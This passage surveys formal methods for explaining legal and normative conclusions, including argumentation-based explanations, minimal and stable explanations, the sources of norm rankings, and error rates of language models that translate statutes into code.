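- D would make B permissible, and either the facts do not establish D or C is at least as specific as D.

The definition also works with obligation and permission swapped. Suppose a lorry is known to exceed the 12-metre limit, but nothing establishes that the excess comes from an aerodynamic device. Its owner learns that the lorry may not drive because it is over the limit, and that it was not shown to meet the exception for lorries that are over by at most 500 millimetres because of such a device. The owner therefore knows what the lorry would need to qualify.

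The definition also gives Billie a natural answer. The reason she must not tell the neighbours that she is coming is that she is not going, rather than that she is going. Ciabattoni and colleagues discuss a data-protection case with the same structure. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has done so, an agreement with the customer requires it to keep the data. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.

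The violated duty is handled better here than in the dialogue. The duty to process data lawfully remains among the norms, and the system can still report that the company has violated it. But the duty no longer guides the decision about what to do next, because the unlawful processing has already happened. The duty to erase is labelled with the fact that triggered it, so the reader can see that it is a response to a violation.

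Ciabattoni and colleagues take one of their legal examples from a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Germany required motorway users to pay a toll but gave owners of cars registered in Germany a tax benefit of the same amount. Austria objected that this discriminated against other Europeans. Ciabattoni and colleagues represent the tax benefit as a permission not to pay, and add the generalisations that most people with a car registered in Germany are German and most people without one are not.

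In an extension of Åqvist's logic that can handle "most", it follows that non-German users normally must pay and German users normally need not. The contrastive explanation is that a user is German rather than non-German, which matches the court's finding of indirect discrimination. Neither toll norm mentions nationality, so a list of the norms applied would not have shown this. However, the explanation describes the law's usual effect and can be wrong for an individual. An Austrian who lives in Munich and has registered a car there would receive the tax benefit because of the registration.

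Ciabattoni and colleagues note that they do not rank norms, so if two norms conflict and neither has the more specific condition, both obligations stand. They also note that the explanation can depend on which of Åqvist's systems one chooses. For example, suppose drivers in poor visibility must use low-beam headlights, fog lights or both, but in a tunnel the only lights they may use are low beams. A driver whose low beams are broken enters a foggy tunnel. In system G, the driver's duty to use low beams or fog lights conflicts with the duty to keep the fog lights off. System F does not derive the first duty. Ciabattoni and colleagues consider G's answer correct, and plan to test the framework on more examples.

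### What a licence holder would learn

The credit law from the earlier sections is a useful comparison because its outcome depends on a ranking. A licence holder who is insolvent and therefore banned asks why credit activity is forbidden rather than permitted.

Van Berkel and Straßer's dialogue cannot provide the answer, as it has neither permissions nor rankings.

With Rotolo and Sartor's definitions, the person learns that the licence would prevail without the insolvency, but that losing the licence would not lift the prohibition, because the default would still apply. The person can also learn that the prohibition depends on the preference for s4, the norm about bans, over s2, the norm about licences. Deleting that preference produces a tie, and reversing it makes the activity permissible.

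Under Ciabattoni and colleagues' definition, there is no explanation at first, because the system finds the activity both forbidden and permitted. The person is both banned and licensed, and being banned is not more specific than being licensed. The designer could add a norm that forbids credit activity to anyone who is licensed and banned. The explanation would then be that the person is licensed and banned, rather than just licensed. But the designer would have to write such a norm for every conflict that a ranking now settles.

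### A taxi in a hurricane

All of these explanations leave out the principles behind the norms. A more recent system from the project Logical Methods for Deontic Explanations (LoDEx) includes them. LoDEx also supported Ciabattoni and colleagues' work. According to FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, the project involves researchers in Vienna, Bochum and Luxembourg and runs from January 2024 to December 2026.

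In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) supervise a simulated taxi that learns its route by trial and error. A passenger asks to go east to a hotel, but there is a hurricane, so the taxi goes west towards a shelter. One norm requires the taxi to take the passenger to the destination, which serves the value Duty. Another requires it to reach a safe place in an emergency, which serves the value Safety.

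For each possible move, the program counts the norms that the taxi would violate, and it allows only the moves with the fewest violations. If several moves tie with at least one violation each, it compares the values behind the violated norms. In the example, going east, north or west would each violate three norms. The explanation first traces each obligation to the facts behind it. The hurricane counts as an emergency, so the taxi must be in a safe place, but because there is a passenger, it must also be at the destination. The explanation then shows that going east promotes Duty but opposes Safety, and that Safety ranks above Duty, so the taxi should avoid going east.

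The passenger thus sees the losing norm, the value behind it and the ranking that decided the conflict. To produce this conflict, Neufeld and van Berkel had to remove a norm that, in an emergency, would have suspended the duty to reach the destination.

The ranking also matters only to break ties in the number of violated norms. A move that violated one norm about safety would be chosen over a move that violated two norms about duty, even though safety ranks higher. The explanation would then have to cite the number of violations, and a passenger might reasonably ask why two minor violations should count for more than one serious one.

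LoDEx's *Publications* lists other related papers from 2026, on reasoning with values in norm-based argumentation, a conversation-based approach to inference, and extracting proofs to use as explanations.

### Adding the defeated rival to the list

LeSAC could produce a similar explanation without any new reasoning. It already builds the losing arguments and records their norms and principles, but Definition 11 does not collect them.

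Suppose someone asks why the system rejected the conclusion β. Let C be an argument for β, let D be an accepted argument that defeats C, and let C′ be the part of C whose conclusion D attacks. The list should then also contain:

Rej(β) = Norms(C) ∪ Norms(D) ∪ LastPrin(C′) ∪ LastPrin(D) ∪ {<}

Here < is the priority ordering, restricted to the last principles of C′ and D. For the duty to stay sober and the ban on credit activity, this adds:

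| Accepted conclusion | Original list | Losing norm | Its principle | Deciding ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(Roger is sober) | n4, n5, p5 | n6: passengers need not be sober | p6 | p6 < p5 |
| O(¬credit) | s5, s4, q4 | s2: licence holders may engage in credit activity | q2 | q2 < q4 |

Roger could then read that passengers may normally drink because they do not have the driver's responsibility, but that the need for a driver to control the car and watch the road takes priority. The licence holder could read that the licence would normally permit credit activity, but that the principle behind the ban takes priority over the one behind the licence.

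D has to be the argument that defeats the rival, which may differ from the one that supports the conclusion. The system also accepts the default argument against credit activity, but that argument's only norm, s1, ranks below s2. A list that compared s1 with s2 would suggest that the licence should have won. The relevant comparison is still between s2 and s4.

The explanation must also compare principles at the step where the rival argument failed. In the earlier example of the discharged debts, norm s6 defeats the ban argument at its first step, so the licence holder may resume credit activity. A regulator might ask why the ban did not prevail. Comparing the last principles of the complete arguments would make the decision look like a mistake, because the ban argument ends with s4, which outranks both s6 and s2. Rej(O(¬credit)) instead gives the ranking of q5 below q6, which shows that the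 person no longer counts as banned under the law.

Sometimes no ranking resolves the conflict. If the designer's preference breaks a tie, as it does between the tree and the street lamp, the list has to include that preference. If no accepted argument defeats the rival conclusion, the system has not rejected it, and the explanation should present the question as open.

Several arguments may also support a rival conclusion. Roger's dog has one claim to protection as property and a stronger one as a living being. An owner who believes that the dog's life matters will not be satisfied to learn that people come before property. Unless the user asks about a particular argument, the list should therefore include the strongest argument for the rejected conclusion.

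## What can be left out, and does the explanation survive new facts?

Under Definition 11, one conclusion can have several explanations, as the credit law showed. An insolvent licence holder could receive either the ban list or the default list. The ban list contains the norms on insolvency and bans (s5 and s4) and the principle q4. The default list adds the general prohibition s1, with its principle and ranking.

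The choice is easy here, because a program can drop s1 without weakening the case against this person. Often, though, neither list contains the other, and the program needs a rule for deciding what to leave out. The list it chooses may also fail when someone brings up another fact.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal explanations

*Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) defines three ways to shorten the explanation of why a system accepts an argument A. All three use only *relevant* arguments, which do not attack themselves and which attack or defend A, directly or through a chain of other arguments.

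- A set of arguments is *sufficient* for A if its members are relevant to A, do not attack one another, and defend both A and themselves against every attack.
- An argument is *necessary* for A if it is relevant to A and no set that defends all its members, and is free of internal attacks, can contain A without it.
- An explanation is *minimal* if no other explanation has fewer elements. In a weaker sense, it is minimal if no other explanation consists of only some of its elements.

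Their main example is a graph of six arguments. With a story added about a customer who wants a refund, it looks like this:

| Argument | Claim | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A | The shop owes a refund | B |
| B | The customer waived the refund | C, E |
| C | The shop hid the waiver clause | D |
| D | The shop showed the clause | C |
| E | The customer was a minor | F |
| F | The customer was an adult | E |

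Nothing settles the dispute between C and D or the one between E and F. The customer needs to win only one of them, so {C} and {E} are each minimal sufficient sets for A. {C, E} is also sufficient, but not minimal. Neither C nor E is necessary, because each is sufficient without the other. The shop has to win both disputes, so {D, F} is the only sufficient set for B, and both D and F are necessary.

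The answer can change if the explanation consists of facts instead of arguments. In Borg and Bex's graph, argument C has the premises r and s, and argument E has r and t. Suppose r is the testimony of a friend who was in the shop and knows the customer's age. Neither C nor E is necessary for the refund, but the testimony is, because both arguments depend on it. A program that looked for necessary arguments and then listed their premises would miss the testimony. Borg and Bex therefore replace each sufficient set of arguments with its premises before looking for what the sets have in common.

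The same method works for norms. Both lists for the insolvent licence holder contain s4 and s5, so these two norms are necessary for the prohibition on these facts, but s1 is not.

Borg and Bex treat rejected arguments separately. One argument is necessary for the rejection of another if the system would accept the second without the first. The ban argument is both necessary and sufficient for the rejection of the licence argument, so an explanation for a licence holder who asks why the licence did not help needs to mention the ban.

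### When the shortest list misleads

Suppose the insolvent person has no licence. The default argument then needs no defender, so its list shrinks to s1 and q1, while the ban list still contains s5, s4 and q4. A program that prefers the fewest elements will select the default list. The person reads that credit activity is forbidden by default, obtains a licence, and only then discovers the ban. The ban list alone would also mislead, because someone who cleared their debts would still need a licence. Anyone who wants to get the prohibition lifted needs both lists, since removing one ground leaves the other in place.

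Borg and Bex find a similar problem in an example based on a system that the Netherlands Police use for complaints about online trade. The system asks buyers questions and determines whether their answers amount to fraud under article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code. For the example, Borg and Bex wrote nine simplified rules. Under these rules, a case is usually fraud if the buyer paid and one of the following holds:

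- the product arrived but seems fake;
- nothing arrived, and the seller gave no contact details;
- nothing arrived, and the seller gave false contact details.

To cover all possible complaints at once, they gave the program every answer together with its opposite. This produced 35 preferred extensions, of which ten contain an argument for fraud and 25 an argument against it. They then compared several ways of shortening the explanations in terms of the buyer's answers:

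| Method | Resulting explanations for fraud |
|---|---|
| Fewest premises | paid, nothing arrived, no contact details |
| Sufficient sets with the fewest premises | paid, nothing arrived, no contact details; or paid, product arrived, product seems fake |
| Necessary premises | paid |

The first method collects all the defenders of the fraud argument in each extension, then chooses the shortest collection. It misses fake products because the defenders in those extensions also include a premise about contact details, which is irrelevant to whether a product is fake. Borg and Bex conclude that minimality "can be a rather crude measure for explanations."

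Starting from sufficient sets removes the irrelevant premise, so the explanation includes the fake product again. However, it still leaves out false contact details, because that argument needs four premises and the others need three. This is a serious omission, since false contact details are the first form of deception in Borg and Bex's paraphrase of article 326. The weaker kind of minimality, which removes only superfluous premises, would keep the false contact details.

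The necessary premise is useful for a different purpose, which is showing buyers that they have no case unless they paid. But people also pay in honest sales, so the premise cannot explain why a particular sale was fraudulent.

### Labelling each argument with its reasons

Liao and van der Torre (2020), in *Explanation Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, show how accepted arguments depend on one another by giving each a label, which is the set of arguments that explains it. They call a method of assigning labels an *explanation semantics* and propose seven principles for such methods:

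- *Uniqueness*: each accepted argument has only one label.
- *Acceptance*: labels contain only accepted arguments.
- *Indirect defence*: if one starts with the label and keeps adding whatever the collected arguments defend, one eventually reaches the explained argument.
- *Direct defence*: the label defends the explained argument without any additions.
- *Minimality*: no smaller part of the label would achieve indirect defence.
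- *Transitivity*: if b is in the label of a, then everything in the label of b is also in the label of a.
- *Explanation inheritance*: anything in an argument's label is also in the label of one of its defenders.

The principles narrow the choice of labelling but don't always settle it, because uniqueness applies only within one labelling. Suppose four arguments attack each other in a circle: a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d and d attacks a. One can accept either a and c or b and d. Eight labellings satisfy uniqueness, acceptance, indirect defence and minimality. If one also requires direct defence, the only labelling for a and c is circular, with each explaining the other. Transitivity rules out this labelling but allows one in which a explains both.

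Direct defence and minimality can also conflict. In the credit law, the ban argument defeats the licence argument, which defeats the default argument. Direct defence puts the ban argument in the default argument's label, but minimality removes it because an empty label still achieves indirect defence. The ban argument needs no defender because nothing defeats it, and once added, it defends the default argument.

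Liao and van der Torre prove that if a semantics satisfies uniqueness, acceptance, indirect defence and minimality, every argument in the grounded extension has an empty label. A licence holder who received the default argument with its minimal label would therefore learn nothing about the ban.

To build labels that avoid this, Liao and van der Torre use a *defence graph*, whose nodes are pairs of arguments. The pair ⟨x, y⟩ means that x attacks an attacker of y, and ⟨ø, y⟩ means that y has no attackers. One pair attacks another if any argument in the first attacks any argument in the second. One then chooses an extension of this graph in the usual way and reads the labels from its pairs. There are two methods:

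- The *direct* explanation of y contains every argument x that appears in a pair ⟨x, y⟩.
- The *root* explanation of y follows the pairs back and keeps only arguments that defend themselves, either directly or through a loop.

For the credit law, the important pairs are ⟨ø, ban⟩ and ⟨ban, default⟩. The direct explanation of the default argument is therefore the ban argument. The ban argument has an empty label because nothing defeats it. Both root explanations are empty because neither argument defends itself.

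Without the preference for s4 over s2, the ban and licence arguments defeat each other. In the extension that forbids credit activity, the ban argument then defends itself, so it is the root explanation of both itself and the default argument. Root explanations thus identify the open choices on which the other conclusions depend. Direct explanations are more useful when a ranking has already settled those choices, as LeSAC's ranking is meant to do.

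### Adding facts to the credit law

The methods so far take the facts as given, but in a legal dispute the other side may produce new ones. For example, a restaurant that has to admit a service dog may exclude the dog if its handler fails to control it. An explanation of why the restaurant has to admit the dog may be correct for the facts known at the time, but it no longer holds once this new fact is added.

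In *Inference to the Stable Explanations*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022) introduced the *stable explanation*, which supports the same conclusion whatever evidence people find later. They describe the search for one as a restricted form of *abduction*, which is reasoning back from a conclusion to assumptions that would account for it.

Di Florio and colleagues apply the idea to arguments, using the credit law. The norm s3 now matters. It permits credit activity to people who act for a licensed principal, and it ranks above s1 but below s4. One can see the problem by adding facts one at a time:

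| Known facts | Credit activity | Deciding norm | Facts that would overturn this |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | forbidden | s1 | a licence, or acting for a licensed principal |
| licensed | permitted | s2 | insolvency |
| licensed, insolvent | forbidden | s4 | none |

A new fact could overturn the last explanation only by triggering a norm that defeats one of its steps. Only s2 and s3 permit credit activity, and s4 outranks both. No norm leads to the conclusion that someone is not banned, so nothing can attack the step from insolvency to the ban. The insolvency is a fact, and new facts must be consistent with it.

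The formal definition uses a set Lit(R) of facts that someone could add. It contains the conditions of the norms R and their negations, except for those that a norm can establish or refute. In the credit law, it covers whether the person has a licence, is insolvent or acts for a principal, and whether the principal has a licence. It does not include "banned", because s5 determines who is banned. If F is the set of known facts, an explanation of φ is stable when:

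- for every consistent set F′ with F ⊆ F′ ⊆ Lit(R), the same arguments still explain φ.

Stability assumes that the norms and their ranking stay fixed and that facts are only added. If the person pays off the debts, the insolvency is no longer a fact, and the explanation fails even though it was stable. An amendment to the law can have the same effect.

A new exception can also make a stable explanation unstable. Suppose the credit law includes s6, the norm from an earlier example that exempts people from the ban if a court has discharged their debts. Insolvency alone would no longer guarantee the prohibition for a licence holder, because a discharge might be discovered later. The facts would also have to include that no court has discharged the debts.

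A permission can become stable in the same way. A licence makes it stable only when combined with the fact that the person is not insolvent, since s5 can then never apply. However, Di Florio and colleagues' explanation consists of arguments, and "not insolvent" is not a condition of s2, so the licence holder would see the same explanation whether or not the permission was stable. A more useful explanation would include the facts that rule out exceptions, even though minimality would remove them.

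An explanation can also be unstable even when its conclusion is stable. For the insolvent person without a licence, the prohibition and the ban list both hold whatever new facts are added. The default list would fail if a licence were added to the facts, because the default argument would then need the ban argument to defend it. A program that selected stable lists would therefore give the ban list, which would spare this person a pointless application for a licence.

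### When the new facts are obligations or permissions

Sometimes the new information is a legal obligation or permission from another statute. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues cover this case in a second paper from 2022, *Stable Normative Explanations*. Di Florio and colleagues later reused its main title.

Their statutory example is Part VIIC of Australia's Crimes Act 1914, which deals with spent convictions. Once a conviction is spent, the person may generally withhold information about it. Section 85ZZGB makes an exception for disclosures to certain people and bodies if two conditions hold:

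- another prescribed law requires or permits the recipient to obtain and deal with information about people who work, or want to work, with children;
- the disclosure is for that purpose.

Someone who reads only the general provisions could therefore wrongly conclude that a job applicant may withhold a conviction, because they would miss a permission in a different statute.

Governatori and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A conclusion is *stable* if it survives any consistent addition of facts. It is *deontically stable* if it survives the addition of any obligations and permissions, though ordinary facts might still overturn it. Every stable conclusion is also deontically stable.

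The spent-conviction rules illustrate the difference between stability and deontic stability. Suppose we know only that the conviction is spent, which gives the applicant a right to withhold it. Learning that an agency may screen people who work with children does not trigger the exception, because the disclosure must also be for that purpose. The right is therefore deontically stable. It is not stable, because we could also learn the purpose, which is an ordinary fact, and the exception would then apply. If we already know the purpose, learning of the agency's permission is enough to remove the right, so the right is not even deontically stable.

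Governatori and colleagues also extend the credit law with a penalty. They write a ⊗ b to mean that a person must do a and, if they violate that duty, must do b. Here, the first duty is to refrain from credit activity, and the second is to pay a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Engaging in credit activity is not a stable basis for the penalty, since a licence would remove the prohibition.

They appear to be wrong to classify a licence as a stable basis for permitting credit activity, because their ranking does not put the licence norm above the ban. If it emerges that the licence holder has a duty to pay and does not, their rules make the holder insolvent and therefore banned, so the system can no longer derive the permission. Di Florio and colleagues' later version ranks the ban above the licence and correctly treats the licence explanation as unstable.

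### The cost of checking

Computing what follows from a given set of facts is fast. Both versions of the credit law use Defeasible Logic, a family of logics for rules with exceptions. The time needed to compute all the conclusions is polynomial in the size of the rule set, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. For the basic form, without variables, *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that the time grows in proportion to the size.

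Checking stability is much harder. Di Florio and colleagues report that it is *co-NP-complete*, and Governatori and colleagues obtain the same result for the version with obligations and permissions. For problems in the class co-NP, a "no" answer always has a short proof. Here, the proof is a set of new facts that overturns the explanation, which can be confirmed by running the system once. Showing that an explanation is stable requires ruling out all such sets. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. No known method solves all instances of such a problem in polynomial time.

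Each of n open facts may remain unknown or turn out to be true or false, so there are 3ⁿ possible sets. The insolvent licence holder's case has two open facts, which give nine sets. Twenty open facts give almost 3.5 billion. A good program would not have to test them one by one, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

Many explanations in a large rule set may still be easy to check. For each step of an explanation, a program can list the norms whose conclusions conflict with it. If the norm used at that step outranks all of them, no new fact can overturn the step. This test is enough for the ban in the credit law. When the test fails, the explanation may still be stable, for example because the facts that would trigger the conflicting norm contradict the known facts. The program then has to search further or report that the result is undetermined.

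Governatori and colleagues conclude that an automated system that questions users to determine their legal status is generally not feasible without additional heuristics. The Dutch police have such a system for fraud complaints. It can stop asking questions when no further answer could change the result, a condition called stability. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), detecting stability is co-NP-complete for a simple version of ASPIC+ under the grounded extension. Even so, the police already used the general procedure both for fraud complaints and to classify suspicious web shops. Worst-case complexity therefore does not prevent useful systems in a narrow area of law.

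Researchers have since developed exact methods for larger problems. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes algorithms for stability that use answer set programming, in which the programmer states a problem as logical rules and a general-purpose solver searches for solutions. It also covers *relevance*, which concerns what missing information is still worth gathering. Deciding relevance is NP-complete under the grounded extension. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies relevance for whole sets of arguments and determines its precise complexity for all the common types of extension except the grounded one, which the police prefer because it is the most cautious.

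These results do not carry over directly to LeSAC, because Yu and Lu take its strict rules from first-order logic, for which no algorithm can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. To check stability, a designer would first have to restrict the strict rules to a manageable set, as Yu and Lu do in their case studies.

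## Where do the principles and their ranking come from?

A stable explanation still holds when new facts emerge, but only while the norms and their ranking stay the same, and someone has to choose them first. If Roger, the passenger who must stay sober, learns that drivers' need to control the car takes priority over passengers' freedom from responsibility, he could reasonably ask who decided that.

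In LeSAC, the principles and their ranking come from the designer. Yu and Lu describe their rankings as reasonable because they agree with legal and ethical intuition, and cite no statute or judgment for them. They let a manufacturer's own preferences, such as the one for hitting a tree, decide only when the principles leave a tie. But if the ranking of the principles also rests on the designer's intuition, law and preference are less distinct than they appear.

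### A drunk passenger and two rankings

The designer's role was easier to see in L-ASPIC, the 2022 forerunner of LeSAC, where Yu and Lu gave each norm one primary principle. They did this partly to make results easier to explain in legal terms and partly to settle conflicts between norms.

In their example, a driverless car hits someone who needs emergency aid. The only passenger is drunk, and the design treats that passenger as the driver. In simplified form, the important rules are:

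- caused an accident and someone is injured ⇒ move the injured person to safety
- caused an accident and someone needs emergency aid ⇒ give aid
- drunk ⇒ do not leave the car
- moving or aiding the injured person → leave the car

The first two norms serve the principle that human lives should be protected as a priority. The third serves the principle that AI products should avoid extra safety risks for their users. In the only complete extension, the passenger leaves the car and helps if the first principle ranks higher, and stays inside if the second does. The words "as a priority" in the first principle don't affect the result, because the program uses principles only as labels and doesn't process their wording.

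A regulator who put accident victims first and a carmaker who put customers first could therefore each get a correct explanation, even though their designs were opposite. L-ASPIC at least labels the ranking in each explanation as a particular user's. LeSAC's definition drops that label, so a reader may mistake one designer's ranking for the law's.

### Conflict rules in the law itself

Legal systems have their own rules for conflicts between norms. Rotolo and Sartor mention three, which lawyers usually call by their Latin names:

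- *lex superior*: a norm from a higher source prevails, as a constitution does over a statute;
- *lex posterior*: a later norm prevails over an earlier one;
- *lex specialis*: a more specific norm prevails over a more general one.

These rules explain some rankings but not all. In the credit law, s2 outranks s1 because it is more specific, covering only licence holders while s1 covers everyone. The rules don't place s4, the norm about bans, above s2, because both belong to the same law and neither is more specific. That ranking has to come from the purpose of a ban, which would be useless against licence holders if a licence could override it.

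Rankings can also come from past judgments. Rotolo and Sartor describe a 1998 proposal by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor to read a precedent as two competing rules and a preference between them. The features of the case that favour the winning side form the condition of one rule, and those that favour the losing side form the condition of the other. The winning side's rule ranks above the other. A later court may still decide differently if the new case has an additional relevant feature.

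LeSAC's ranking can contradict the law's own rules for resolving conflicts. Those rules compare norms by source, date and scope, while LeSAC compares the principles behind them. In the restaurant case, the health code serves public health and the ADA serves equal access. A designer who ranks principles by importance could easily put public health first. LeSAC would then keep the service dog out, although federal law requires the restaurant to admit it.

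### Arguing about the ranking

In the 1990s, Prakken and Sartor developed systems in which a statement such as "s outranks t" is itself the conclusion of an argument, so that the parties can dispute it. Suppose the county rewrote its health code after the ADA took effect, and the restaurant owner points out that later law prevails. With s for the federal norm and t for the county's, the dispute looks like this:

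- u1: s is federal and t is local ⇒ s > t
- u2: t is later than s ⇒ t > s
- u3: ⊤ ⇒ u1 > u2

Nothing attacks the argument from u3, so the system accepts that u1 outranks u2. The argument from u1 therefore defeats the argument from u2, and the system accepts that s outranks t. With this ranking, the argument for admitting the dog defeats the argument against it. The owner can then read that the federal norm prevails because it comes from a higher source, and that a norm's source matters more than its date.

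Priority rules can also have exceptions. For instance, the designer could add an exception to u1 for public health rules that keep dogs out of swimming pools.

The chain of reasons has to end somewhere. Constitutional law supports u3, and constitutional law in turn rests on a practice that courts accept. But the system needs to give a further reason only when someone disputes the last one, and until then the owner receives a legal answer instead of a designer's intuition. LeSAC cannot currently give such an answer because its ranking of principles lies outside its formal language, so no argument can support or attack the ranking.

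When no rule resolves a conflict between norms, Rotolo and Sartor suggest that a sceptical approach may be best, especially for norms that impose obligations or sanctions. Under this approach, neither norm prevails, so nobody incurs a penalty under a norm that the law has not clearly ranked above the other.

### Priorities as numbers

The usual conflict rules are little help to a carmaker that sells in several countries, since French law is neither higher than Japanese law nor a special case of it. For such carmakers, *A Quantitative Legal Support System for Transnational Autonomous Vehicle Design* derives the strength of a rule from its wording:

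| Type of rule | Typical words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | must, must not, prohibited | 1 |
| Requisite | should, should not | between 0.5 and 1 |
| Suggestive | recommended | above 0, up to 0.5 |
| Permissive | may, permitted | 0 or more, below 0.5 |
| Not explicit | none | 0 |

People assign the weights by hand. The French ban on speed radar detectors has a weight of 1, and the British and Japanese permissions to install them have a weight of 0.3. The article gives no reason for choosing 0.3 rather than 0.2 or 0.4. The weight ranges for permissions and recommendations overlap, so a permission could outweigh a recommendation.

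Each argument starts with the weight of its last norm. The program then calculates how acceptable the argument is from its own weight and the scores of its attackers, and how rejectable it is from the acceptability of its attackers. One method emphasises the strength of the attackers, another their number, and a third combines the two. The table gives acceptability first and rejectability second, for the radar detectors and for the side of the road:

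| Rule | Starting weight | By strength | By number | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: no detector | 1 | 0.90, 0.14 | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| UK, Japan: install detector | 0.3 | 0.17, 0.47 | 0.15, 0.53 | 0.14, 0.57 |
| France: drive on the right | 1 | 0.68, 0.40 | 0.31, 0.70 | 0.28, 0.75 |
| UK, Japan: drive on the left | 1 | 0.68, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.56 |

The French ban is more acceptable than installation under every method, so the manufacturer has a reason to leave the detector out. However, the ban's acceptability falls from 0.90 to 0.33 when the number of attackers matters most, because the ban has two attackers. For the same reason, the French rule on driving on the right scores lower than the British and Japanese rules on driving on the left, although all three are equally binding in their own countries. The scores measure how much trouble a rule causes for a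 design meant for all three markets, which is useful to a manufacturer, but they do not rank the rules by legal force.

Some of the conflicts are also artificial. The program represents the permission to install a detector as "install", but a car without one breaks no rule in any of the three countries. It also treats urban speed limits of 40, 48 and 50 km/h as incompatible, even though a car that never exceeds 40 km/h obeys them all.

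The other cross-border system, by Yu and colleagues, labels each rule with one number for its country and another for its strength. When a British car enters the American market, the two countries' rules about which side to drive on are equally strong, so the designer can give priority to the target country and have the car drive on the right. The British ban on turning at a red light prevails over the weaker American permission, even though the ban has no legal force in the United States. A car that waits at the light is lawful in both countries. Here too, the number reflects a cautious design policy. Yu and colleagues offer alternatives, such as complying fully with whichever country has the highest priority.

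### Do principles have a fixed rank?

The legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Robert Alexy held that principles have no fixed order and that courts weigh them in each case. According to Dworkin, a rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle has a weight and can be outweighed in one case and prevail in the next. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case that Dworkin made famous, a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The law on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Yet the law sometimes lets people do so. For example, someone who trespasses on a neighbour's land for long enough may acquire a right to cross it.

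Alexy added a rule for weighing two principles: the more a decision interferes with one, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The result therefore depends on how much is at stake on each side, not only on which principle is more important in general.

If this is right, a fixed ranking can misstate the law. In the case of the dog in the road, LeSAC puts the passenger's safety above the dog's life, however small the danger to the passenger. If the designer counts a small risk of a bruise as a danger to Roger, it outweighs the certain death of Pongo. Nor can a single ranking of equal access and public health give the right result in both service dog cases, because equal access takes priority in the restaurant and public health takes priority in the swimming pool. Yu and Lu came close to conceding the point in 2022, when they wrote that protecting lives defeats protecting money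 "in many, but not all contexts".

The best reply comes from Alexy's own theory. When a court weighs two principles, it establishes that one takes priority over the other *under certain conditions*. Alexy held that each such result amounts to a rule, with those conditions as its "if" part. A ranking can therefore record the outcome of weighing for a particular type of case, such as service dogs in dining areas. Carmakers also have a practical reason to want a ranking, since they must settle how a car will brake before any accident happens. A regulator can also inspect a policy more easily than a judgment the car makes on the road.

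This reply justifies narrow rankings, but it does not justify ranking broad principles in the same order for every case. The conditions in LeSAC's principles, such as "while driving" and "when it is safe", appear only in the wording, which the program does not check. The designer would have to move them into the norms, or into rules about priority such as u1. Even then, a case that nobody foresaw may fall outside the conditions, and the system should report that it has no ranking for that case.

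The numbers in the cross-border systems depend on the wording of a rule and stay the same whether a particular decision puts a life or a street lamp at risk. They therefore do not resolve the objection, although they look like weights.

### Choosing a reading before writing a norm

A designer also has to decide what a legal text means before turning it into a norm. Read literally, Article 575 of Italy's penal code, the homicide provision, covers only the death of "a man". The courts apply it to victims of either sex, so the norm should begin "causes the death of a person".

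Rotolo and Sartor represent this choice as an argument whose conclusion is a reading of the text. It uses *canons of interpretation*, which are accepted grounds for reading a provision in a certain way. These include the ordinary meaning of the words, coherence with other provisions, the purpose of the law, and general principles. Simplified, the argument runs:

- i1: ⊤ ⇒ read Article 575 in its ordinary sense, so that it covers only males
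- i2: the constitution guarantees equality regardless of sex ⇒ read Article 575 in line with that principle, so that it covers everyone
- i2 > i1

LeSAC starts from the norm that results from this argument. Its explanation of a homicide conviction would list the norm about persons, but not show that the code's word is "man" or that the reading as "person" rests on a constitutional principle. If the programmer had used the literal reading, the explanation would list that norm with no more sign of doubt.

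For Italian homicide law the courts have settled the reading, but for driverless cars they often have not. Lu, Yu and colleagues discuss the rule that a driver must not be drunk in a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). They describe three possible readings:

- The car is the driver. Cars are never drunk, so it always complies.
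- A human in the car is the driver and must be sober, but this is not the developer's concern.
- The car has to ensure lawful operation, so it must check that at least one sober passenger is available.

Roger's duty to stay sober fits the second reading and perhaps the third, but he has no such duty under the first. His explanation omits the choice between readings. Lu, Yu and colleagues recommend that designers prepare for every reading a court might adopt, as a company's in-house lawyer does, rather than pick one as a judge would. A designer could do this by running the system once for each reading and showing which conclusions change.

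### When language models translate the statutes

So far, people have done most of this translation by hand, which is slow. The plan for the quantitative system is to use language models to extract norms and to tell "must" from "should". Any mistake the models make about a norm will then appear in every explanation that uses it.

Models usually write code that runs. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), the older model GPT-4o translated the data breach laws of 13 US states into Python code that almost always compiled, and the code scored highly for correctness. But a program that runs may still contain a different rule from the statute, as *Law And Order* (2026) points out in a study of tax law.

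*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples from a January 2024 model. After a warm-up, three of four test statements produced code that passed as correct but was wrong. In one, about a satellite and the International Space Station, the code ignored altitude when it measured distance, so it treated two points 400 kilometres apart vertically as the same place. Newer models will do better on such statements, but nothing in the output would have alerted a reader to the error.

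*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports error rates for models that wrote code for a solver, a program that works out what follows from logical constraints. The models had up to three attempts to repair code that failed. Claude's answers were wrong in 25.5% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.7%. DeepSeek's code was still unusable after these attempts in 23.6% of cases. All of Claude's code was usable, so its errors all came from programs that ran but gave the wrong answer.

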